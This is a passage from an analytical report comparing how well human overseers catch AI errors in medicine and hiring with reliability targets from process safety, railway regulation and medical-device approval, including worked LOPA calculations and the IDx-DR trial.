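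The audit also found six drafts that omitted something. When the same physicians wrote notes on those cases by hand, they left out the same item 58% of the time, which suggests the missing details were not very important. Counting these omissions as AI errors would have inflated the miss rate, because many doctors do not consider them errors.

*For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human reviewers reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of the same notes, the reviewers left a serious error in about one affected note in eight. *For the record* adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing.

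At work, though, people do not check everything. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 survey, healthcare professionals reported verifying about 70% of the content that AI drafted for them. If errors were spread evenly, they would miss about 30% even if they caught every error in the parts they checked, and about 53% if they caught errors at the same rate as the knee clinicians. They may do better by concentrating on passages where they expect mistakes, but the survey could not determine whether they do.

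Records of editing are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) reports that physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted notes unedited, but some of those notes may have needed no changes. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians, so even a reliable average would reveal little about a particular overseer.

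### Hiring, lending and public administration

The largest experiment outside medicine produced no miss rate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that tested whether they repaid money. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

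One group made decisions without AI. A second group had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, but that group still followed the generic AI's advice as often as the second group followed the fair AI's.

Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants in both groups chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed the overall pattern. People who decided alone tended to favour women, while those with the generic AI tended to favour men. The fair AI reduced the gender bias but not the nationality bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. However, the professionals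 probably weakened the generic AI's bias, since a company that let the system decide by itself would have followed it every time.

No single choice in this experiment counts as a missed error, because a man chosen over a woman may have been the better applicant. The discrimination appears only across thousands of decisions, so Gaudeul and colleagues could measure how far the AI moved the group's choices, but not what share of discriminatory recommendations each person caught. A detection test for this kind of harm would also have to measure shifts in a group's choices, or use applicants who differ only in gender or nationality.

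An experiment at the University of Washington came closer to that design. Participants saw five candidates, four of them with equal credentials, and picked three to interview with advice from a simulated AI that had no, moderate or severe bias. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people's choices followed the AI's bias, so the weak influence that the Joint Research Centre found may not hold for other tasks and interfaces.

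There is less evidence from public administration. Green's 2022 review, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, questioned such policies before most of these experiments took place, and Gaube and colleagues cite it when they say that people may sometimes be unable to provide effective oversight. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. But it also mentions child welfare experts who did correct bad advice.

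### Changes that lowered misses

Warnings are among the better-supported ways to help people notice AI errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people classified images of tissue for a fictional disease. In the first, some of the 175 students were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. Those told about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions, although the two statements are equivalent. A general warning also helped. But in the third experiment, people who received both the warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked alone. This evidence suggests that providers that have to declare an accuracy of 98% under Article 15 could help overseers a little by also stating that one output in 50 is wrong.

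*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan in 2025. According to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to spot its errors. Half then received advice from ChatGPT with errors inserted in three of six cases, and they still relied on it. The trial supports the conclusion that trained physicians remain vulnerable to automation bias. It had no untrained group for comparison, so it does not support the newsletter's broader conclusion that training does not prevent this bias.

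Explanations of the AI's reasoning have done little to improve clinicians' accuracy. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Explanations can make laypeople less accurate. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool for skin conditions. Explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right but lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians did not show this pattern.

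Wang and colleagues suggest showing less of the AI's advice. Clinicians were most often misled when the AI was unsure, even though the researchers had warned them about such cases and the screen showed the AI's confidence. The team estimated that withholding the AI's 16 least trustworthy diagnoses would have reduced the number of times it misled someone by 41.7%, but total mistakes by only 8.6%, from 290 to 265. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the team chose which diagnoses to withhold using the same data and did not test the change on clinicians. A later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), found that withholding advice helps when the person is better than the AI, and that showing all of it is better when the AI is better.

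*Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on hiring, found that how well people decided depended on how thoroughly they verified the AI's output. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that showing separate ratings for each candidate helped more than showing a single overall score. Reminding people that they were responsible for the decision did not help, which casts doubt on rules that rely on naming an accountable person.

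The evidence on how time per case affects misses is only indirect. Knee specialists spent about as long on each scan with the AI's help as without it, while clinicians from outside the specialty cut their average from 16.1 to 8.9 seconds. These clinicians were also misled most often, but they had less expertise, so their speed may not be the reason. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (2026) notes that existing reviews mostly recommend remedies without evaluating whether they work.

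### From the laboratory to the workplace

The experiments differ in how often the AI was wrong, and all but one had far more errors than a deployer would tolerate:

| Task | AI outputs that were wrong | AI errors missed | Correct outputs overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds, last block | 100% | 42% | None to override |
| Knee scans | 9% | 33% | 0.7% |
| Mammograms | 30% | 55–80% | 18–20% |
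| Discharge notes, invented content | 2% | 1 of 6 | No figure |
| Hiring and lending | No agreed standard | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be calculated |

Researchers use high error rates because rare errors take many drafts to collect. If one draft in 50 contains an invented fact, collecting 100 such errors takes about 5,000 drafts. Smaller samples give imprecise estimates. In the case of the discharge notes, one miss among six physicians is statistically compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from below 1% to about 64%.

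Miss rates at work could be higher or lower than in these experiments. The same people would probably miss a larger share of errors at work, because errors are rarer there and people become less suspicious. Fatigue and competing demands would also raise the miss rate. But doctors at work can examine the patient, consult a colleague and order another test, none of which the heart-sound participants could do.

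The choice of participants adds to the uncertainty. Experience made a large difference to the results for mammograms and knee scans, so a miss rate measured on trainees could be much too high for a specialist department, and one measured on specialists could be much too low for a night shift staffed by trainees. Experience made no difference in the heart-sound experiment, where only 23% of participants were experienced doctors.

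These results still matter for a provider judging residual risk. The provider in the earlier example needed overseers who missed no more than 25% of the AI's 200 errors, but the heart-sound participants and the knee clinicians both missed a larger share in their experiments. Overseers who performed like the knee clinicians would miss 33% of the errors, leaving 66, and would wrongly override 0.7% of the 9,800 correct outputs, adding about 69 more.

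## Process safety: reliability levels and the limit on credit for a human

The provider in the earlier example started with the number of uncorrected errors it could accept and worked out the miss rate its overseers had to meet. Engineers in refineries, chemical plants and fuel depots have set targets for protective equipment in much the same way for decades. They also rely on people to respond when equipment goes wrong, and they usually assume that even a trained person in a well-designed plant will fail about one time in ten.

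### From tolerable risk to required reliability

IEC 61508 is the main international standard on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industries. Engineers using either standard define safety functions, each of which guards against a particular hazardous event. For example, to keep a fuel tank from overflowing, a sensor measures the fuel level and a controller closes a valve if the level is too high.

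Such a function may sit idle for years. What matters is its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when the plant finally needs it. This is the equivalent of a miss rate. A division gives the PFD that a function has to achieve:

required PFD = tolerable frequency of the accident ÷ frequency of demands

A demand is an event that would cause the accident if nothing stopped it, such as a pump that keeps running when the tank is full. If demands come once every ten years and the tolerable frequency is one accident in 1,000 years, the function may fail one time in 100, a PFD of 0.01. IEC 61508 divides the possible PFDs into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

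| Level | PFD | Reduces the frequency of accidents by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These bands are for functions that the plant needs no more than once a year. For functions used more often or continuously, engineers state the number of failures per hour instead, according to the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

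For simple equipment, the PFD depends on how often hidden faults develop and how soon someone finds them. If faults develop at a rate of λ a year and engineers test the equipment every T years, a fault stays hidden for about T/2 years on average, so the PFD is roughly λT/2. A valve that jams once in 100 years and is tested yearly has a PFD of about 0.005. There is no such formula for a person, who may respond perfectly in a test and still miss an alarm the next day.

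Like a miss rate, the PFD measures only failures to act, so a system that often shut down the plant unnecessarily could still have a low PFD.

### How the tolerable frequency is chosen

The division needs a tolerable frequency, which no engineer can measure. British companies commonly start from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 policy document that Burnup and Smith, two risk consultants, describe as widely used in industry. It sets three boundaries for a person's yearly risk of death:

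| Yearly risk of death | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable for workers, with few exceptions |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable for both |

A risk between the upper and lower boundaries is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable, so a company has to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that companies might have to spend up to ten times the benefit.

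HSE chose these boundaries by judgement. The limit for workers comes from its earlier document on nuclear power stations, and the limit for members of the public is ten times stricter because others impose the risk on them. HSE compared the lowest boundary, 1 in a million, with the background risk of death from all causes, which is about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. It calls all three figures guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite" because they reflect the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999/2000, the death rate in British construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers.

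HSE proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if such an accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. This figure comes from the industrial sites on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to residents, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

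A company cannot use one of these limits directly in the division. The limits for individuals cover every hazard a person faces from the work, but the calculation covers only one type of accident. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) makes this point about a study of a kerosene tank. The company also has to allow for accidents that kill nobody.

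Suppose a depot's operator decides that tank fires may add no more than 1 in 100,000 to a neighbour's yearly risk of death, a tenth of the limit for the public. If one fire in ten would kill that neighbour, the operator can tolerate one fire every 10,000 years, or 0.0001 fires a year.

### A worked layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a common way to do the rest of the calculation. The team estimates how often something will start the accident, lists the independent layers that could stop it, and multiplies that frequency by the layers' PFDs. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) explains that if the result exceeds the tolerable frequency, the team can express the missing risk reduction as the PFD of a new safety function.

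At the depot, suppose the equipment that controls filling fails once every five years, or 0.2 times a year, and that a fire would follow each time if nothing intervened. The layers together need a PFD of 0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005. One layer might be an operator (here, a control-room worker) who hears an alarm and stops the pump. Another might be an automatic valve. The reliability that the valve needs depends on how much the team trusts the operator:

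| PFD credited to the operator | PFD needed from the automatic function | Level |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | 0.0005 | SIL 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | SIL 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | SIL 1 |

Each tenfold increase in trust in the operators lowers the requirement for the equipment by one level, which gives the company a financial reason to rate its operators highly. Tested yearly, the valve would just meet the target of 0.005. To reach 0.0005 by testing alone, engineers would have to test it about every five weeks, so they would probably install a second valve or a better one.

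If the operator really fails 30% of the time and the valve has a PFD of 0.005, fires will occur 0.0003 times a year, three times the tolerable frequency. The valve would need a PFD of about 0.0017 to compensate. Both values are within SIL 2, so a team that checked only the level would not notice the shortfall.

The multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. A broken level gauge that feeds both the alarm and the valve would disable both. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls in the Application* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) quotes four conditions from IEC 61511 for a valid layer. It must address a specific hazardous event, share no cause of failure with another layer, be dependable, and allow regular checks that it works. The paper adds that an alarm by itself is not a layer. The team has to count the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the means of stopping the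 flow as one layer, because a failure in any of them lets the tank overflow.

### How much credit an operator gets

HSE gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on demand. A probability as low as 0.01 may be achievable, but only if the company takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps monitoring them. The often-quoted 0.1 is therefore a normal limit, but a company with good evidence can claim a lower probability.

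An alarm and response that are together credited with reducing risk by more than a factor of ten must meet the requirements for SIL 1 or higher, according to EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm*, a definition from an industry association of equipment users. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* (2020) applies the same threshold. Such a function counts as a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511, even though a person is part of it.

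An operator with a PFD of 0.1 cannot meet that standard, because the equipment also fails sometimes. If the sensor, alarm and valve together fail 4% of the time and the operator fails 10% of the time, the whole function fails about 13.6% of the time. For the function to fail less than 10% of the time with this equipment, the operator would have to fail less than about 6% of the time.

HSE summarises the conditions that EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems, sets for safety-related alarms. The alarm has to be independent of the normal control system, stand out from other alarms, have the highest priority and stay in view while it is active. The operator needs a written procedure and training for a response that is simple, obvious and always the same. Finally, "the claimed operator workload and performance should be stated and verified." Article 14 of the AI Act does not require this for human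 overseers.

The operator also needs enough time to respond. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, a conference presentation, lists response time, training and the reliability of the alarm among the main influences on the PFD. It also covers the effects of nuisance alarms and alarm floods, in which more alarms arrive than an operator can handle. The PFD does not count false alarms, but they still matter because too many of them make the operator less dependable.

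The limit of 0.1 also applies to a plant's ordinary control system. Chambers and Pearson explain that, as a protection layer, this system can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most. The operator and the control system get the same credit because neither has been designed and verified to the standard for safety functions.

Companies apply the limit unevenly. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some gave alarms no credit, while others credited them with reducing risk by a factor of 100. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, by Stack and Delanoy of Dow Chemical, describes an assessment method that the company developed because its teams found it hard to tell how much credit was appropriate.

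Most overseers of AI have a harder task than these operators. An alarm alerts the operator to a problem, and the procedure specifies what to do. The clinicians reviewing knee scans had to find the AI's errors for themselves, and they missed 33% of them, far more than the 10% that a PFD of 0.1 allows.

### Estimating the probability of human error

A plant seldom has enough real emergencies to measure how often its operators fail, so analysts estimate the probability. In THERP, which Alan Swain developed in the 1960s and later adapted for nuclear power stations, the analyst breaks a task into steps, such as noticing an alarm, reading a gauge and turning a switch, and looks up an error probability for each step in a table. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress, and for the chance that one error makes another more likely, and combines them.

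HEART, which Jeremy Williams published in 1985, is quicker. The analyst chooses the closest of several generic tasks, each with a basic error probability, and then adds conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of that maximum applies:

error probability = basic probability × [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1] for each condition

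Changing the state of a system by following a procedure, with some checking, has a basic error probability of 0.003. A shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11. If the analyst thinks 40% of that effect applies, the factor is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5. Inexperience can multiply the probability by up to 3, and if 50% of that effect applies, the factor is 2. The estimated error probability is then 0.003 × 5 × 2 = 0.03.

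An analyst who left out both conditions would report 0.003 and make the operator look ten times as reliable. Chambers and Pearson found this mistake in studies from fuel depots, where analysts had picked a generic task and applied no conditions.

SPAR-H, a later method for the US nuclear regulator, starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies these by a factor for each of eight influences, including available time, stress, training and the quality of the procedures. If there is barely enough time for a diagnosis, for example, the factor is 10, which raises the estimate to 0.1.

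Tests of these methods support using them only for rough estimates. In a validation exercise led by Barry Kirwan in the 1990s, 30 assessors used THERP, HEART or a third method, JHEDI, to estimate 30 error probabilities for which real data existed. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, and about 38% within a factor of three. A later international study compared predictions from different methods with the performance of nuclear operators in a simulator at Halden, Norway. The predictions differed noticeably between methods, and a US follow-up found large differences even between teams using the same method.

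A tenfold error equals a whole SIL. If an estimate of 0.03 is accurate only to within a factor of ten, the true value could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.3, so the estimate cannot show whether an operator deserves a credit of 0.1. The estimates are more useful for comparing designs and identifying which conditions cause the most errors. Chambers and Pearson make a similar case for them, although they also consider operator reliability less predictable than equipment reliability. Fatigue, illness, the time of day and reliance on colleagues can all change an operator's reliability from hour to hour.

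### Failures built into the design

A PFD treats failures as random. This is reasonable for a valve that corrodes, but a programmer who enters the wrong limit for a tank creates a fault that recurs whenever the same conditions arise. A second controller with the same software would fail at the same moment. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure, which only a change to the design, the procedures or something similar can remove.

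The standard therefore requires more for a SIL than a target failure rate. Developers have to follow a controlled process from the first hazard analysis through design, testing and later modification, with more demanding methods at higher levels. HSE also recommends using different technology for different layers, so that one design mistake does not disable them all. However, no formula converts a careful process into a PFD, so a claim that software meets SIL 3 depends partly on confidence that good methods produce few faults.

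AI errors are often systematic, since a model may make the same mistake on every similar input, and some human failures are systematic too. An operator who fails to respond correctly to 10% of alarms might be inattentive one time in ten, or might misunderstand one kind of alarm and get it wrong every time. The average is the same, but in the second case the plant has no effective human protection against the hazard behind that alarm. A test would reveal the problem only if it included enough alarms of that kind.

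### What the reviews after Buncefield found

In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour ignited and exploded. Investigators later recommended that the industry assess the reliability of its tank protection systematically, and fuel companies submitted LOPA studies to HSE. Two reviews of such studies show how much the results can depend on who does the calculations.

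Chambers and colleagues at HSE's laboratory collected data from 15 studies and examined seven in detail. Eleven of the 15 sites relied on an operator to respond to both a high-level alarm and a separate alarm set at a higher level. The studies' analysts usually assumed an operator error probability of 0.1, which they had copied from an example in the standard without showing that it fitted the site. One study used a failure probability of 0.3 for the operator's response, and the reviewers considered even that reasonable only if the operator had nothing else to do.

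Five studies gave two alarm layers a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.19 each, which follows if the equipment and the operator each fail 10% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a combined PFD of 0.036. But if the same person answers both alarms, and would miss the second for the same reason as the first, the combined PFD is about 0.11, three times as high. Many of the studies did not show that their layers were independent.

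Estimates of how often something would start an overflow ranged from about 0.0002 to 12 times a year. Differences in the depots' size and in how they received fuel probably don't explain so wide a range. One company had entered a valve's failure probability of 0.011 per delivery as if it were a yearly frequency. With a delivery every three days, the reviewers put the rate at about 1.3 failures a year. The same company used a risk target 30 times looser than the one the reviewers thought might suit an accident with a single death. It concluded that it needed no further protection, but later decided to install a SIL 2 system.

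Another study reduced its estimated risk tenfold by taking credit for staff training and for the site's fire alarm and emergency procedures. The reviewers advised removing both credits. Only one of the 15 studies tested how much its conclusion would change if an assumption was wrong.

These mistakes leave plenty of room to choose figures that produce a convenient answer. The reviewers did not accuse anyone of doing so, and the recommendations suggest that the companies did not, since 11 of the 15 studies proposed a new or replacement system with a SIL rating, which would have cost the companies money. Poor data and inexperience explain most of the problems at least as well as manipulation does. The distinction may matter little to a regulator, because a figure without supporting evidence is unreliable whatever the motive.

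HSE and the industry published more detailed guidance in 2009, and Chambers and Pearson discuss the studies that followed. Supporting evidence had improved, but some teams now claimed that operators made only one error in 1,000 attempts, which HSE's specialists regarded as very low. In one study, two operators checked the level in a tank, and the team multiplied their error probabilities to get one in a million. This assumes that the operators' errors were independent, but colleagues at the same site can make the same mistake for the same reason. An engineer at another company could not say where its error probabilities came from, only that the company had always used them. None of the teams listed a human factors specialist.

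Chambers and Pearson recommend using the site's own records where possible, choosing cautious values where evidence is weak, and having an outsider review the result. These steps make it harder to fit the figures to a preferred answer, but they can't create data on events that almost never happen.

### Railway targets that leave people out

EU railway law sets much stricter targets than a human operator could meet, but they apply only to equipment. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) added them to the rules on railway risk assessment. If a failure could directly cause an accident with multiple deaths, the target is at most one failure in a billion operating hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous use. If the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one, the target is one in ten million hours. Equipment that meets its target needs no further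 risk reduction, provided the developer also controls systematic failures through a suitable safety and quality process.

The amended text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) excludes "human operators and their actions" from its definition of a technical system. The targets therefore do not limit how often a driver may pass a red signal or a signaller may overlook a train. They also do not apply to the railway as a whole.

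People can still affect the target for the equipment. A company may use a less demanding target if it demonstrates that a barrier outside the system keeps the railway equally safe. The barrier can be operational or organisational, so a signaller's check could justify less reliable equipment. The company would need to estimate how often that check fails, but the Regulation does not supply a figure.

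The Regulation contains a safeguard that most of the fuel-depot studies lacked. When a company estimates a risk explicitly, minor changes in its assumptions must not lead to significantly different requirements. The depot in the worked example would have difficulty passing this test if it assumed a failure probability of 0.04 for the operator. The valve would then need a PFD of 0.0125 (SIL 1), but raising the operator's figure to 0.06 would lower the required PFD to about 0.008 (SIL 2).

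### Functional safety and AI

Most functional safety standards predate modern AI, and some forbid its use. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, describes how developers might use AI in safety functions or protect people from machines that AI controls. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it in full.

It classifies AI systems partly by whether they make decisions within a safety function or work outside the function but affect how often the plant needs it. An AI that controlled the filling of the depot's tank would be in the second group. If it let the tank get too full once a year instead of once every five years, the protective layers would need a PFD of 0.0001 instead of 0.0005.

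The classification also depends on whether developers can show that the AI is safe enough. For Class I, existing standards suffice, while for Class II, developers need additional methods to fill the gaps. For Class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report appeared. Deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III, so a company cannot give such a model a SIL simply by measuring its error rate.

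ISO and IEC are preparing a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to follow the report. Part 1 sets requirements for AI in safety functions and for conventional functions that protect against AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, DIN's page on the German adoption of that part. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026.

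The 2024 report also considers a human supervisor who approves the AI's decisions or intervenes in critical situations. It suggests showing the supervisor a simulation of the outcomes of different decisions. But it warns that supervision sometimes fails to reduce risk enough and can create new risks. In its example, an autonomous car slows down because of black ice, and the driver, who hasn't noticed the ice and doesn't understand why the car is slowing, takes over. The driver has wrongly overridden a correct output, a kind of mistake that a PFD for the supervisor would not count.

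## Medical devices: numbers for the device, none for its user

The EU's railway targets cover equipment but not the people who work with it, and medical device regulation has a similar gap. A company that sells a diagnostic device may have to show that the device detects a stated share of disease cases. If a doctor or nurse operates the device, the company also tests whether they can use it safely, but usually with small groups and no limit on how many may fail.

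### The manufacturer decides what risk is acceptable

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no levels (ISO, 2019). The draft AI standard prEN 18228 takes the same approach. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, explains that manufacturers often first set a policy for all their products and then criteria for each one. One of its sample policies rules out any device that could cause death, even if that keeps some products off the market. Another requires the company to reduce risks as far as possible regardless of cost, which is stricter than HSE's approach to industrial sites because HSE takes cost into account.

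For most devices with significant risks, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can reject the manufacturer's case. In the EU, a certification company called a notified body can do the same.

### Testing users without a pass mark

IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering, covers the risk that people will use a device wrongly. Emergo by UL (2023), a consultancy, describes it as a general blueprint that regulators outside the US widely accept. Manufacturers that want to sell in the US follow FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), which recommends testing users on critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm.

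The manufacturer recruits at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients. It gives them only the training that real users would get, waits so that they can forget some of it, and then watches them perform every critical task without help. It has to define success for each task beforehand. When someone makes a dangerous mistake, the manufacturer looks for the cause and changes the design if it can. FDA states that the test is not meant to measure how often people make an error or to judge the device against numerical criteria.

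In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient, and two others find the screen for that step confusing. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, and nobody repeats the mistake in the next test. In another example, several participants skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger because they are used to skipping it. A new design would probably not change this habit, so FDA would accept the remaining risk without an estimate of how many users skip the wipe.

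FDA supports the figure of 15 with a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which groups of 15 software users found 97% of the known problems on average. Fifteen people may well be enough to reveal a confusing screen, but too few to measure a failure rate. If all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%. About 35 people would have to complete the task without failure to rule out a rate above 10%, the rate usually assumed for an operator in a well-designed plant.

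The FDA avoids numbers mainly because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine, so it considers the severity of the harm a better guide. Manufacturers have also tried to game numerical targets by claiming to have beaten them without explaining the risk from the remaining failures. Slides from a board at the US National Academies give the example of a target for 90% of first-time users to program an infusion pump in under five minutes. A limit on overseers' misses could cause the same problem if companies met it without asking which errors their overseers still missed.

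FDA revised the guidance in August 2026. Research Collective, another consultancy, reports that the revision added definitions, shortened the section on documentation and removed an appendix on how to structure reports. Emergo by UL concludes in *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) that FDA's core expectations have not changed.

### A device that had to meet a number

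IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness and is best treated early. In April 2018, it became the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary doctor's practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether it has found more than mild retinopathy. If it has, the practice refers the patient to an eye specialist.

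*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the device on 900 people with diabetes at 10 practices. The staff had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Professional photographers took wider and more detailed images of the same patients' eyes. Three expert readers graded these images without seeing the AI's results, and their majority verdict served as the ground truth. The device's manufacturer paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software and denied the manufacturer access to it until the data were final.

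Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The device detected 173 of them and missed 25. It also flagged 65 of the 621 patients without the disease. The trial had preset goals for sensitivity and for specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 85% | 82.5% |
| Value the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
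| Result, after statistical adjustment | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8–91.2% | 88.3–92.7% |

To succeed, the trial only had to show that the device's true sensitivity was above 75% and its true specificity above 77.5%. The researchers used the higher goals of 85% and 82.5% to calculate how many patients they needed. With 198 diseased patients, an observed sensitivity of about 81% would have passed the statistical test. The confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial did not establish that the device meets that goal. Establishing this with the same observed sensitivity would have taken almost 900 patients with the disease. For specificity, the whole interval is above the goal.

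The result did hold under a harsh assumption about missing data. Forty patients had no expert grading, and when the researchers assumed the device had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity fell to 80.7%, but the interval still excluded 75%.

Abràmoff and colleagues say only that the goals reflect expected enrolment and regulatory requirements, and that they discussed the goals with FDA. FDA's decision summary, reprinted in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives the same explanation. Neither document derives 85% from the number of people who might lose their sight. The goal may have looked reasonable compared with current practice, since eye specialists who examined patients directly had found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases in three earlier studies.

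FDA did not make the goals a requirement for later devices. Manufacturers of this type of device must report sensitivity and specificity under realistic conditions, with confidence intervals, but FDA's rules set no minimum for either. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists acceptance criteria of more than 82% sensitivity and more than 87% specificity for a similar device that FDA cleared in 2022.

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in the trial, which tested the device in real practices. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the trial's newly trained photographers and partly to its more demanding ground truth.

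The trial also had one target for people, which was that newly trained staff capture usable images from at least 80% of patients. They did so for 96%. But they did not have to judge whether the AI's diagnosis was right, so the target covers operating the device but not overseeing it.

### What happens to a missed patient

Patients whose disease the device misses receive a negative result and advice to be screened again in 12 months, just as healthy patients do (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). FDA considered this risk acceptable because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so later screenings may find it. FDA also expected regular eye examinations to catch some of the missed cases. The device detected 37 of the 38 patients with the most urgent disease, those whose photographs showed a threat to their vision.

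Repeat screening gives less protection than the miss rate implies. If each screening missed 13% of cases independently, two in a row would miss fewer than 2%. But in a separate test, staff screened 24 patients ten times each, and the device gave 23 of them the same answer every time. It would probably repeat a mistake on an unchanged eye, so next year's screening helps mainly if the disease has become easier to see. Regular examinations are an unreliable backup too, because fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule. The same statistic supports FDA's decision, since many of these patients would otherwise have had no examination.

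### Comparing a new method with current practice

A non-inferiority margin is an alternative to a fixed goal. It is the largest amount by which a new method may be worse than current practice. Researchers choose the margin before the trial, and the new method passes if the confidence interval for the difference between the two methods excludes any loss as large as the margin.

Suppose current practice detects 85% of disease and the margin is five percentage points. Three trials might produce these results:

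| Diseased patients per group | Current practice | New method | 95% interval for the difference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 85% | 84% | −8.1 to +6.1 points | Fails |
| 1,000 | 85% | 84% | −4.2 to +2.2 points | Passes |
| 5,000 | 85% | 83% | −3.4 to −0.6 points | Passes |

The first trial fails because it is too small to rule out a large loss. The third passes even though it shows that the new method is worse. Accepting the margin means accepting that the new method could miss almost 50 more cases for every 1,000 people with the disease.

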